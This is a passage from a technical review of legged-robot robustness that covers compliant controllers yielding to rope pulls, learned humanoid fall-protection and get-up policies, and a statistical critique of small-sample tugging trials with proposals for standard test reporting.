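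This softness also makes the robot yield to the weight of a load, much as it would to a hand, and the operator cannot make it stiffer. With a 5 kg load, the robot could not hold its body up while walking, and its lower legs often touched the ground. Such contact could count as a fall under the stricter definition of failure that Nguyen and colleagues used for their safety filter.

The controller in *GPO* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also commands torques, but its training starts with a narrow range of torques that gradually widens. When people lifted the legs of a Go2 running it, the robot adjusted its posture smoothly without needless steps, though the paper describes this response without measuring it. The counted trials involved shoves, such as a 5 kg dumbbell dropped against the robot's side. The robot stayed up in all ten trials, compared with none for the same kind of controller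 trained without the widening range and eight for a controller that had learned with help from position control. A torque controller can therefore recover well from an impact, but these trials didn't test how it responds to a rope.

### Humanoids

A humanoid has less room to yield with its whole body, and the survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes staying balanced while compliant as a significant challenge. Much of the work has therefore gone into the arms. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to imitate springs at its shoulders, elbows and hands. The operator can set a ceiling on the spring force, between 5 and 15 N. The arm resists more the further someone pulls it from its path, until the force reaches the ceiling. The resistance then stops growing and the arm moves with the pull. Lu and colleagues checked the range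 against the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. The ceiling applies to the springs the network imitates, so the real contact force can differ.

Other controllers let the operator set the stiffness. In *CEER2* (2026), it ranges from 100 to 600 N/m, so a steady 30 N pull would move the hand 30 cm at the softest setting and 5 cm at the stiffest. The stiffness can also differ along each axis, so a robot could hold a tray level while letting a person guide it sideways. In collisions, the compliant humanoid in *SoftMimic* (2025) pressed with slightly more than half the force of a stiff one.

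*CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), released in November, extends yielding to the whole body. In training, a simulated spring pulls on the torso or a limb, and the robot can weaken the pull by moving towards the spring's anchor. While the spring pulls, the score rewards low force. If the desired force is zero, the reward for the robot's task drops out entirely until the pull ends. The network can thus learn whether to bend an arm, turn or step. In one simulated comparison, a spring on the walking robot's torso pulled with 11.5 N, against 17.7 N under the same design without this training. Under stronger pulls, the robot also completed its task more often than with the other methods tested, so a robot can yield for a while without abandoning its task.

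### Robots on a leash

If a pull is meant as an instruction, the robot can use it to steer. In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree Go1 followed an elastic leash without using a force sensor. A network estimates the force from the last ten sensor readings. The robot ignores horizontal forces of 10 N or less. Above that, it walks in the direction of the pull at 0.05 m/s per newton, equivalent to a damping of 20 N·s/m, and turns to face the person. In hardware tests, it walked forwards, made tight turns and turned 180 degrees.

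The rule makes the robot start abruptly, because its commanded speed jumps from zero to 0.5 m/s when the pull passes 10 N. Errors in the estimated force also change the commanded speed. In a test on the standing robot, the network estimated a 45 N sideways pull at 50.1 N, an error that would add about 0.25 m/s.

A more basic problem is that the network cannot distinguish a person's pull from the weight of a load. An 8.5 kg load, which the same robot carried in another trial, weighs about 83 N. If the body pitches by 7 degrees, about 10 N of that weight acts along the body, enough to be mistaken for a tug on the leash. The researchers tested carrying and leash guidance separately, so they didn't have to resolve this ambiguity, but a robot that does both at once would have to.

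A robot can also obey a tug without moving along with it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier guide robot, by DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang, whose software treats a tug as a request to turn left or right at the next opportunity. The robot can then resist the pull itself and still follow the request.

For guiding blind people, standing firm may be the better choice, since much of the information passes from the robot to the person. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), participants found the robot's guidance less clear and felt less secure when they switched from a rigid harness handle to a leash. They noticed the robot's movements late when the leash was slack, and many had to hold the leash tight. A robot that gives way easily would similarly make its guidance less clear. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) adds that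 a robot's default controller can already withstand the pulls that researchers have measured on real guide dogs. A guide robot therefore has little need to yield in order to stay upright.

### When to stop yielding

A robot that follows whoever holds the rope will also follow them towards a staircase or into traffic. The damping rule responds only to the force, so a speed limit slows the robot without stopping it from going there. A spring would at least limit how far it goes. The collision filters described in the previous section could also correct the yielding velocity before it reaches the legs, but neither SAC-Loco nor the leash-guided Go1 includes one.

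Another objection is that giving way takes the robot off its path. At a damping of 60 N·s/m, a 30 N pull lasting three seconds moves it 1.5 m. SAC-Loco returns to its commanded speed quickly. In the test with forces of up to 100 N, its average speed error while nothing was pulling was 0.11 m/s, compared with 0.16 m/s for FACET. But recovering its speed doesn't return the robot to its path, so a route planner has to correct its position. If the robot is caught on something, the planner also has to detect that it has stopped making progress.

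The robot still needs a rule for when to stop yielding, and SAC-Loco provides a practical one for balance, using the critic to trigger the switch to the recovery network. This switching has almost no downside under moderate forces. Below 200 N, changing the threshold hardly affected the results, which suggests that the recovery network was seldom activated unnecessarily.

However, the rule does not let the robot refuse a pull. Even the recovery steps usually go in the direction of the pull, because the robot has to put its feet there to stay up. The critic also receives no information about the ground ahead. If a person led the robot towards a staircase with a gentle 20 N pull, the robot's balance would not trigger the critic before it reached the edge.

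## The case for making falls harmless

Giving way works only while the robot can step fast enough to keep its feet under its body. Xu, Li and colleagues point out in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) that no existing method prevents every loss of balance. In *iGPC* (2026), a simulated humanoid that could grab a rail to steady itself still fell in 4.88% of trials when pushes changed its velocity by 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, and in 17.19% at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. Better training, a safety filter or a compliant gait can raise the force a robot withstands, but somebody can always pull harder. On this view, recovering safely has to include falling without damage and getting up again.

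The argument is stronger for humanoids than for robot dogs, because humanoids fall further. The Unitree G1 is 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg. If it toppled stiffly about its feet like a uniform pole, its head would hit the ground at √(3gL), or about 6.2 m/s, where L is its height. A robot dog's torso dropping 0.30 m reaches only about 2.4 m/s. A humanoid's head and hands also contain some of its most fragile parts, and its metal body absorbs impacts poorly and can't heal, as *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Cutting a humanoid's power makes it collapse, so Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that even its emergency stop needs a controller that keeps it balanced.

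### SafeFall: predicting the fall, then softening it

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two networks to a walking robot. The first, a fall predictor, checks fifty times a second whether the robot is safe or falling. When it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, the second, a protective policy, takes over from the walking controller and moves the joints to limit the damage.

Researchers collected examples of falls by making a walking controller fail in simulation. In each of 81,920 runs, they applied up to three of six types of disturbance, including foot slips, control delays and sudden changes of up to 2 m/s in the torso's velocity.

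A stumble turns into a fall gradually, so the exact moment the fall begins is hard to label. Meng and colleagues label the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They leave out the interval in between so that their fall predictor doesn't learn from doubtful labels. The predictor's inputs are the tilt and rotation rate of the pelvis and the angles and speeds of the joints, with no measurement of the outside force.

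The protective policy learns by reinforcement learning in episodes of 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, which cover little besides the fall and the impact. The most important part of its score is a penalty for contact forces, which in slightly simplified form is

penalty = (1/N) Σ w_i [f_i − m_i g]₊ + 0.3 max_i w_i [f_i − m_i g]₊

f_i is the contact force on body part i, m_i g is that part's own weight, and N is the number of parts in contact. The symbol [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero. The first term penalises the average load and the second the worst one, so the robot scores better if it spreads the impact. The weight w_i is 1,000 for the most vulnerable parts, such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. One newton on the head therefore costs as much as 2,000 N on an elbow. Further penalties cover forces inside the joints above their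 mechanical limits, torques above the motors' ratings, and jerky movement.

In training, the robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body lands first. It braces itself with its arms when it falls forward, and turns its upper body to land on its sturdy torso when it falls sideways. It sometimes twists its waist 180 degrees, which a person cannot do.

The main test covered more than 5,000 simulated falls, with starting speeds of up to 4 m/s.

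| What the robot does as it falls | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Hits its head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Holds a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damps its joints | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Uses SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues report reductions of 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk until it hits the ground. A fairer comparison is with a robot that damps its joints, a standard response to a fall. Compared with that robot, the reductions are still large, at 59% and 57%.

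They also used the protective policy, without further training, with an unfamiliar walking controller that had a very different gait. Compared with damped joints, the maximum joint force fell by 48.9%, from 4,780 to 2,444 N, and the maximum contact force by 50.0%, from 5,287 to 2,644 N. They had to retrain the predictor, because the new gait changed the motions that precede a fall. The predictor trains in about five minutes once there are examples of the new controller falling, while the protective policy took 280 hours of graphics-card time.

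Researchers pushed a real G1 from the front, back and side as it walked. Strong pushes triggered the protective policy once the robot's motion showed that it was falling, but gentle pushes, from which it could recover by itself, did not. The paper doesn't report the number of pushes or their force. The robot also stepped off a 30 cm platform and tripped while running at 3 m/s.

The peak impulse over 100 ms was 286.1 N·s, 22.1% less than the 367.1 N·s with damped joints. In the simulations, the impulse fell by a similarly modest 18%. A soft landing removes the same momentum as a hard one over a longer time, so it should reduce the force more than the impulse.

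### Missed falls and false alarms

If a fall predictor misses a fall or reacts too late, the robot falls unprotected, and in the simulations it then nearly always hit its head or hands. If the predictor raises a false alarm, the protective policy makes the robot fall when it would have stayed up.

Predicting falls earlier tends to cause more false alarms. When Meng and colleagues labelled the last 0.1 s before impact as falling, the predictor gave 0.29 s of warning and misclassified 0.04% of stable states. A 0.2 s label gave 0.41 s of warning and 0.06% false alarms, and a 0.4 s label gave 0.70 s and 0.16%.

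Even a 0.06% error rate could be too high. The predictor makes 3,000 decisions a minute, so if its errors were spread evenly, the robot would throw itself down almost twice a minute. The errors probably cluster in near-falls, since the test runs were full of disturbances and the predictor made no errors during controlled pushes on the real robot. But a person tugging on a rope causes near-falls of this kind.

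In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the errors in a harder task, front flips by a simulated G1 under random disturbances. They retrained SafeFall-style predictors, which detected 79% to 86% of falls, depending on the version, while their own predictor detected 91.7%. When each alarm from their own predictor triggered a protective fall, the robot fell in 40.4% of attempts, compared with 37.9% without any protection. The extra 2.5 percentage points were flips that would have succeeded, but the share of attempts in which the robot's head hit the ground dropped from 27.7% to 2.0%.

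The same experiment shows that a fall one controller cannot prevent may be avoidable with another. When Ju and colleagues responded to the alarms with a policy trained to abandon the flip and land the robot on its feet, the robot fell in only 7.4% of attempts. SafeFall's predictor could likewise classify avoidable falls as unavoidable, because it is trained on falls that one particular walking controller failed to prevent.

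Trying to land upright is risky, though, because when the robot fell anyway, the peak force on its head averaged 1,076 N, compared with 22 N in the protective falls. Ju and colleagues therefore use a second predictor to judge whether an upright landing is still possible, and make the robot fall protectively if it isn't. With this system, the robot fell in 26.1% of attempts and hit its head in 1.6%.

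Padding protects the robot even if the predictor misses the fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines padding with learned movements that turn the protected parts towards the ground.

### Falling and getting up with one policy

How a robot lands affects how it can get up, so Xu and colleagues train a single policy, called FIRM, to keep the robot's balance, soften a fall and stand up again. They start with five videos of people falling (two forwards, two sideways and one backwards) and getting up. Software adapts the movements to fit the G1, and the researchers keep only occasional key poses from each video.

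For each video, reinforcement learning then trains a network to move the robot through these poses while avoiding hard collisions and abrupt changes in force. Training runs begin with the motors off for up to a second, so the robot is often already falling when the network takes control. The network has to match only a few poses, so it can learn movements between them that suit the robot's own weight and motors.

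A policy trained only on complete falls might let every stumble become a complete fall. Xu and colleagues therefore add shortcuts that, early in a fall, replace the next target pose with one from the getting-up phase in which the pelvis is at a similar height. The robot can then straighten up without going to the ground first.

The resulting 4.5 million examples train a diffusion model, a network that generates a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. Such a model can store several reactions to the same situation, which matters because a robot may be able to save itself by rolling left or rolling right, but not by averaging the two. During a fall, a small network uses the latest sensor readings to choose the most suitable key pose from a stored library, and the diffusion model generates the movements towards it. The small network updates its choice every five steps, so the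 robot can change its plan on the way down.

Under FIRM's control, the G1 stood up in 96% of simulated trials on flat ground, 93% on uneven ground and 56% on wavy ground. HoST, a controller for standing up described in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), succeeded in 99%, 23% and 10% on the same surfaces. With a 20 kg load, FIRM succeeded in 21% of trials and HoST in 5%.

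FIRM also made falls softer than they were with the robot's motors off, but the diffusion model contributed little to this. The peak force inside the joints averaged 41.2 N with FIRM and 41.9 N with a simpler policy that only tracked the human key poses.

On a real G1, FIRM stood up in all ten trials on a mat and in eight of ten on slippery plastic. Unitree's built-in controller succeeded in all ten on the mat and seven on the plastic, so these trials don't show which of the two is better, although the built-in controller relies on a single predefined posture. HoST succeeded once on the mat and never on the plastic. In other demonstrations, the robot running FIRM regained its balance after half a second without motor torque. When a sudden force knocked it over, it spread its arms to protect its torso, then pushed itself up with its arms and knees.

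In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, the same group (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later simulated falls on more varied terrain, including slopes and stairs. FIRM recovered from 22.1% of them, while a new policy with a depth camera recovered from 91.3%. When the real robot ran a version of the new policy without the camera, it sometimes stood up only after its upper body had struck the ground or stairs unsafely. A fall that counts as a recovery can therefore still damage the robot.

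Neither policy controls walking, so a robot on its way to a goal would still need a rule for when to hand over control. In their hardware trials, Azulay and colleagues handed over control once the robot had tilted by 20 degrees. They leave combining the policies with walking to future work.

### What a taut rope would change

None of these papers reports testing a sustained pull. SafeFall's one "rope-induced" fall was a trip during a run. FIRM's disturbances were sudden forces and a brief loss of motor torque, and *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) used blows from a stick and thrown objects. The closest case is *Robot Crash Course*, in which Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a 16.2 kg two-legged robot to fall softly. Their simulated forces lasted up to ten seconds, but were at most 5 N along each axis.

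A taut rope would probably make the robot fall faster. Suppose a 35 kg humanoid has tilted 10 degrees about its feet, with its centre of mass 0.7 m from them. Gravity exerts a toppling moment of about 42 N·m. A 50 N horizontal pull in the same direction, attached 0.8 m up the body, adds about 39 N·m, which nearly doubles the total and leaves the protective policy less time to act. The rope could also twist the torso out of its landing posture, or leave the robot half hanging with its arms off the ground.

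The predictor might also be wrong about whether the robot is falling. A robot that leans back against a steady pull is balanced, but the same tilt without a rope could mean that it is falling. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error with a G1 suspended from a rope. An ordinary learned controller reacted to the normal swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and its emergency movements made the robot oscillate violently.

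Getting up would be harder still, because the robot tips more easily as it rises. Suppose its support extends 0.10 m from the centre of mass towards the puller. By the tipping formula, a kneeling G1 can withstand about 86 N with the rope 0.4 m above the ground. Once it stands, with the rope at 0.9 m, the limit falls to 38 N. Under a steady 50 N pull, the robot could kneel but would topple on the way up, unless it leaned away from the pull or took a step.

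An upward pull can help a robot learn to get up. Huang and colleagues lift the simulated robot by its base at first, then reduce the force as it learns to rise by itself. The finished controller runs without this support, and nobody has tested how it would respond to a rope pulling sideways.

### When every fall counts as a failure

The safety filters for robot dogs count any fall as a total failure, even if the robot lands softly and gets up again. Training a fallback policy this way does little to teach it to protect the robot once a fall is certain.

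This strict rule suits a robot dog, which can often avoid a fall by dropping into a low stance on four feet. A humanoid has no equally stable stance on its feet and needs its arms and knees to get up. Every successful FIRM recovery from the ground began in what the filters define as a failure, so FIRM's success rates cannot be compared with the filters'.

Fall prevention and protection can still work together. Ju and colleagues use as strict a definition of a fall as the filters, and their system tries to prevent a fall before it tries to protect the robot. But it protects only the robot's own parts, and none of the training scores for these falling policies includes a penalty for landing on a person.

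## What tugging tests measure and what they have found

How strong a pull a robot can withstand depends on the floor, the timing and the person holding the rope. No simulator reproduces these exactly, so researchers also pull on real robots. Nguyen and colleagues describe their rope trials in detail and, for one of their two robots, plot the force over time in every run. Their robots stayed upright under some strong pulls, but the trials were few and hard to repeat, which limits what researchers can conclude from them about any one controller.

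### The rope trials on the Spirit S40

The robot had to walk across flat ground to a goal, starting from the same state each time. The researchers tied a rope to its torso and pulled by hand through a dynamometer, which measured the force 1,000 times a second, up to 500 N. A motion-tracking system followed the dynamometer to record the direction of each pull. An alarm with sound and light went off at 40 N and again at 50 N, which are 80% and 100% of the force the safety controller had trained against, so the person pulling could tell when a tug was about to exceed that force.

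The researchers then divided each force record into tugs. Forces of at least 10 N count as part of the same tug unless a gap of a second or more separates them. The gap gives the effects of one tug time to fade before the next begins. One second is probably long enough for a stumble, since it is about six times the 0.17 s that sets how fast a typical robot dog topples, but a robot that has just braced itself may still be standing low and wide when the next tug arrives. A fall counts against the tug just before it, and all earlier tugs in the run count as withstood.

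The S40 made ten runs with the gameplay filter, which simulates the next three seconds before letting the robot carry on, and ten with the critic filter, which relies on a learned estimate of safety. It made ten more with the hand-written gait planner alone.

| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
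| Tugs within about 50 N | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Average peak force, runs without a fall | 67.5 N | 73.7 N | – |
| Average peak force, runs with a fall | 59.8 N | 53.6 N | 56.5 N |
| Lowest peak force in a run with a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |

For a robot rated at 50 N, the bottom row matters most, because the rating covers every pull up to that limit. The robot fell in a run with a peak pull of 40.0 N when it used the critic filter and in one with a peak of 41.4 N when it used no filter, so both controllers failed within the rated force.

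With the gameplay filter, every run that ended in a fall included a pull of at least 52.7 N. This is good evidence for the filter, but it does not quite show that the robot withstood every tug within its 50 N limit. Nguyen and colleagues allow a 10% error, so they count tugs of up to 55 N as within the limit. One run that ended in a fall peaked at 52.7 N, so at least one of the 35 tugs they count as within the limit toppled the robot. The peak forces alone don't show whether the filter met a strict 50 N limit either, because the tug that caused a fall may have been weaker than the strongest one in that run.

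The average peak force in failed runs is a poor measure of how robust a controller is. With the gameplay filter, the average peak was lower in runs where the robot fell than in runs it survived. One reason is that a fall ends the run, so the person has less time to pull harder. The weaker tugs may also have come at worse moments in the robot's step. In failed runs, the average peak was slightly higher without a filter than with the critic filter, although the unfiltered robot fell far more often.

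### A closer contest on the Go2

The researchers pulled on the Unitree Go2 with up to about 200 N, four times the limit used in training. The robot stayed up in eight of ten runs with the gameplay filter and in seven of ten with Unitree's own controller. Both kept it up in all five runs with pulls within the 50 N limit.

This comparison is more demanding than the one on the S40, where the unfiltered robot used a simple gait planner and fell every time. The result shows that a filter trained only in simulation can do about as well as the Go2's commercial controller when the robot is tugged with a rope. The difference of one run is too small to suggest that the filter protects the Go2 better.

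Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence that a robot is safe within its limit. A robot that falls in 45% of such runs would still complete five in a row without falling about one time in twenty.

### What ten runs can show

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, estimates how easily chance could produce a difference like the one between the two filters on the S40. The robot stayed up in 11 of its 20 runs with a filter. If the choice of filter made no difference, chance alone would decide how those 11 runs divide between the two. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to four is

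p = 2 × [C(10,7)·C(10,4) + C(10,8)·C(10,3) + C(10,9)·C(10,2) + C(10,10)·C(10,1)] / C(20,11)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the factor of 2 counts the equally uneven splits in favour of the critic filter. The result is 2 × 31,060 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Two equally good filters would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such experiments, so the rope trials do not show that the gameplay filter is better than the critic filter.

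The same test gives p ≈ 0.003 for the gameplay filter's seven safe runs against the bare gait planner's none, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. For the critic filter's four safe runs against none, p is about 0.09, which is at most weak evidence that the critic filter helps.

The trials on irregular ground, where nobody pulled on the robot, show a somewhat clearer difference between the two filters. All ten runs were safe with one filter, compared with five of ten with the other (p ≈ 0.03).

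Small samples also leave the success rates uncertain. For seven safe runs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 35% to 93%. If the true rates were 70% and 40%, researchers would need about 50 runs with each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, five times as many as they made.

### Why counting tugs doesn't solve the problem

The S40 withstood 95% of individual tugs with the gameplay filter, 79% with the critic filter and 38% without a filter. For the difference between the two filters, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.05 when counting tugs and 0.37 when counting runs. Both figures come from the same 20 runs, so counting tugs may add less data than it seems to.

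The lower figure is misleading because the test treats each tug as a separate trial. Tugs within a run share the same floor, the same person pulling and the same state of the robot's motors and battery. The stance and position in which one tug leaves the robot also affect how it responds to the next. If something makes one run unusually easy, the robot can withstand all the tugs in that run more easily.

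The number of tugs in a run also depends on whether the robot falls. A fall ends the run, so each run can add at most one failure, while a robot that stays up can keep adding successes. The S40 faced an average of 5.6 tugs per run with the gameplay filter, 2.8 with the critic filter and 1.6 without a filter. A person who added a few weak tugs to each safe run would raise the robot's score without improving the robot.

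The three controllers also faced different mixes of tugs. Nguyen and colleagues counted 38% of tugs as exceeding the limit with the gameplay filter, 46% with the critic filter and 69% without a filter. Part of the difference in tug counts may therefore reflect harder pulls. Dividing runs into tugs still helps identify which pull caused a fall, but comparing controllers by run is more reliable.

### The strongest pull a robot withstood

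Nguyen and colleagues also tested how strong a pull the S40 could withstand. They pulled it from the left and right, with the rope at either a shallow angle (up to about 23 degrees above horizontal) or a steep one (about 29 to 57 degrees). In the table, "≥" marks forces that the robot withstood and the researchers could not exceed in ten attempts.

| Controller | Left, shallow | Left, steep | Right, shallow | Right, steep |
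|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stance | ≥151.9 N | ≥173.7 N | ≥140.3 N | ≥142.6 N |
| Safety network trained against an adversary | ≥100.5 N | ≥150.3 N | ≥121.6 N | ≥121.9 N |
| That network combined with the fixed stance | ≥87.1 N | ≥61.1 N | ≥99.3 N | ≥59.1 N |
| Task policy | 83.2 N | 96.9 N | ≥82.8 N | 59 N |
| Safety network trained with random disturbances | 46.4 N | 43 N | 57.2 N | ≥72.1 N |

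According to the paper's text, the adversarially trained network withstood 150 N from all directions, but only one of its four entries reaches that figure, and the lowest is 100.5 N. Since all four are minimum values, the robot might have withstood 150 N from every direction, but the measurements support only about 100 N.

The researchers could not pull harder because the robot moved with the rope. Suppose the rope and the person's arms together stretch like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m, and the person's hands move back 40 cm. If the robot stands firm, the dynamometer records a tension of 200 N. If the robot moves 30 cm toward the person, only 10 cm of stretch remains and the dynamometer records 50 N.

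A robot that follows the rope can therefore get a low score because it handles the pull well. The third row, for the complete fallback policy, probably includes such cases. Its figures are lower than those of either part alone, but all of these figures are minimum values, so they don't show that the combination is weaker. Similarly, the compliant controller never failed in the *SAC-Loco* rope test, so that test doesn't show the controller's limit.

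The fixed stance withstood the most force in every direction, as the tipping formula suggests. A controller that never walks would therefore rank best on this measure alone, so the maximum force is informative only alongside the robot's progress.

Some of these peak forces probably lasted only briefly. If a rope pulled a 15 kg robot with 173.7 N at 29 degrees, it would reduce the load on the feet by about 83 N and pull the robot sideways with 152 N. Staying in place would require a friction coefficient of about 2.4, far more than an ordinary floor provides. The robot must therefore have slid, weighed considerably more than 15 kg, or been under that force for only a moment. Without knowing how long the pull lasted, we can't tell from the peak force whether it was a steady pull or a short jerk.

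The maximum force a robot withstands also overstates its robustness, because it reflects the pull the robot handled best. The task policy withstood 96.9 N in one of these tests, but under the same policy the robot fell in a walking run where the force never exceeded 41.4 N. A safety rating therefore has to be based on the weakest pull that topples the robot.

### The MAGICS trial

The *MAGICS* rope test was even smaller. Wang and colleagues trained one controller with MAGICS and one with the older ISAACS method, each for 1.5 million steps with simulated forces of up to 50 N. On the real Go2, each controller ran inside a filter that relied on a learned safety value rather than the gameplay filter. A person tugged the robot from different angles with varying force.

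The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with the MAGICS controller, even when the force peaked above 120 N. With the ISAACS controller, it fell although the force never reached 120 N. The MAGICS result shows that a controller can withstand more than twice the force used in training, at least briefly, but not how reliably it can do so.

Wang and colleagues call their MAGICS controller "consistently more robust" than the ISAACS controller, but they present only one force record for each, and one pair of trials cannot support that claim. If both controllers kept the robot up in 70% of runs, MAGICS would succeed and ISAACS fail in 21% of such pairs by chance. The person also pulled differently in the two trials, so the ISAACS controller may have faced a worse-timed tug. The MAGICS trial is best seen as a demonstration that the controller works on a real robot.

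### Hitting the robot the same way each time

Machines can make a disturbance easier to repeat. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that hand-pushing, kicking and rope-dragging rarely give consistent or fair results. They want equipment that suits different robots, delivers nearly the same impact each time at the same setting, and does not let the robot's behaviour alter the input. A hand-held rope suits different robots, but its pull varies between trials and changes with the robot's movement.

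Their alternative, which comes from research on car crashes and sports helmets, uses compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line into the robot. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, the ram's peak speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the value predicted from the air pressure. The researchers used the ram to strike Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, from the front, about a metre above the ground, while the robot walked in place.

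The tests comprised 36 impacts across three controllers: a model-based one, a partly learned one and an earlier version of Agility's own. For each controller, the testers raised the pressure step by step and stopped after two falls in a row. The model-based controller did best, withstanding a ram momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about the reported average for an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

Weng and colleagues specify the ram's momentum just before contact, which depends only on its mass and speed, because the force of an impact also depends on the robot. A robot that moves backwards lengthens the contact and lowers the force, just as a robot that follows a rope keeps the tension down. The impulse the robot receives can differ somewhat from the ram's initial momentum because the ram sometimes bounced back. A rebound at 0.5 m/s would add 3.2 N·s to the impulse.

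Even with this equipment, nearly identical impacts had opposite outcomes. With the partly learned controller, Digit recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. With Agility's controller, it fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. Much of this is probably because the ram hit the robot at different points in its step. Weng and colleagues recorded the phase of each step but did not try to control it, because they think a fair test should include variation in gait. A more repeatable disturbance therefore removes one source of variation, but many trials are still needed.

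In a simpler test, described in *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) released a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m so that it struck a Booster T1 humanoid. They estimated that the ball delivered an impulse of up to about 50 N·s. A ball that drops 1.3 m reaches 5.05 m/s and has a momentum of 50.5 kg·m/s, so the estimate is right if the ball falls the full distance and stops when it hits the robot. If the 1.3 m is the height above the floor and the ball hits the robot 0.7 m up, it drops only 0.6 m and has a momentum of about 34 kg·m/s. Photographs show the robot recovering, but the paper doesn't report the number of impacts or the share that ended in a fall.

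### Towards a standard test

Formal standards are at an early stage. The standards organisation ASTM International began work on a test for legged robots in June 2023, with Weng as the technical contact. Its entry for *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of any standard in this area as the reason for the work. ASTM's page for *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists this one proposal and no active standards.

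*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) applied the draft method to a standing Go2. A 500 g steel ball on a pendulum swung into the robot from the same height each time, and the robot's feet always started in the same 25 by 40 cm rectangle. The controller still shifted the robot's body slightly between trials, so the ball did not always hit the same spot. The blow is also light compared with a tug. Even if the ball dropped a full metre, it would have a momentum of 2.2 kg·m/s, less than a tenth of the 25 N·s that a half-second pull of 50 N delivers.

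Balls and rams deliver a shove, and a controller that handles shoves well may still do badly under a sustained pull. *Dysturbance* (2020) comes closer to covering both by proposing a rig for repeatable static and dynamic pushes on different legged robots. A rig that pulls on a rope would also have to control what happens when the robot moves towards it.

### What a tug report should state

Two laboratories could compare their results only if they described the pull as fully as the robot's response. A report should give the force over time for the whole tug, not just its peak, so that readers can work out the duration and impulse. It should also give the rope's direction, its angle and the point where it attaches to the robot.

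A test report should also describe how the puller moved. A weight hung over a pulley would keep the force roughly constant even if the robot moved with the pull. A 5.1 kg weight pulls with 50 N while it hangs still or moves steadily, and with about 40 N while the robot accelerates towards the pulley at 2 m/s². A winch would instead fix the speed of the rope, and the force would depend on how the robot responded, being low if it followed the rope and high if it braced. Either method would let researchers compare a compliant robot with a stiff one, which pulling the rope by hand does not.

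Knowing a robot's mass lets readers compare results across machines of different sizes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) divides each impulse by the robot's weight. An impulse of 4% of body weight for one second changes the speed of any robot that does not resist by 0.39 m/s. The 25 N·s tug on a 15 kg robot equals 17% of body weight for one second.

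That study applied more than 300 pushes to Bolt, a small two-legged robot, and reported the largest impulse it survived in each 45-degree sector. Bolt withstood pushes to its back and sides better than those to its front and most of its corners. One corner was an exception, which the researchers attribute to too few pushes there. Reports of tugging tests should therefore give the number of pulls in each direction as well as the best result.

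How well a walking robot withstands a push depends on its gait and on when in its step the push comes. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a walking humanoid absorbed leftward pushes better at some points in its step and rightward pushes better at others, largely because a swinging leg cannot easily cross the supporting one. Sudden changes in speed of 0.1 m/s caused few problems. Larger ones caused falls mainly when the robot's centre of mass was already moving fast in the direction of the push. An average over the whole step would hide these weak moments, so test reports should record the robot's speed and which feet were on the ground when each pull began.

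Researchers should define a fall before they start, because some tests count a knee on the ground as a fall and others don't. They should report every tug, including those that toppled the robot, and how far each one moved the robot off its path. If a person does the tugging, it helps to run the controllers in random order and not tell that person which one is running. Using one tug per run, or another fixed number, would prevent the more robust controller from collecting extra successes by staying up for more tugs.

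Claiming a lower fall rate requires more runs. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 5% of runs under stated conditions, researchers need 59 runs in a row without a fall, and for fewer than 1% they need 299. Falls during such a long series would be hard on the robot, so Weng and colleagues connected Digit loosely to an overhead rail. In a rope test, that safety line would have to stay slack until the robot fell, because a taut line would also pull on the robot.

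## Whether random disturbances are an adequate test

Many trials without a fall are evidence only about the kinds of force used in those trials. Most developers choose their test forces at random or fix them in advance. Researchers who train adversaries, which learn to make the robot fall, object that such tests miss the rare force that topples it.

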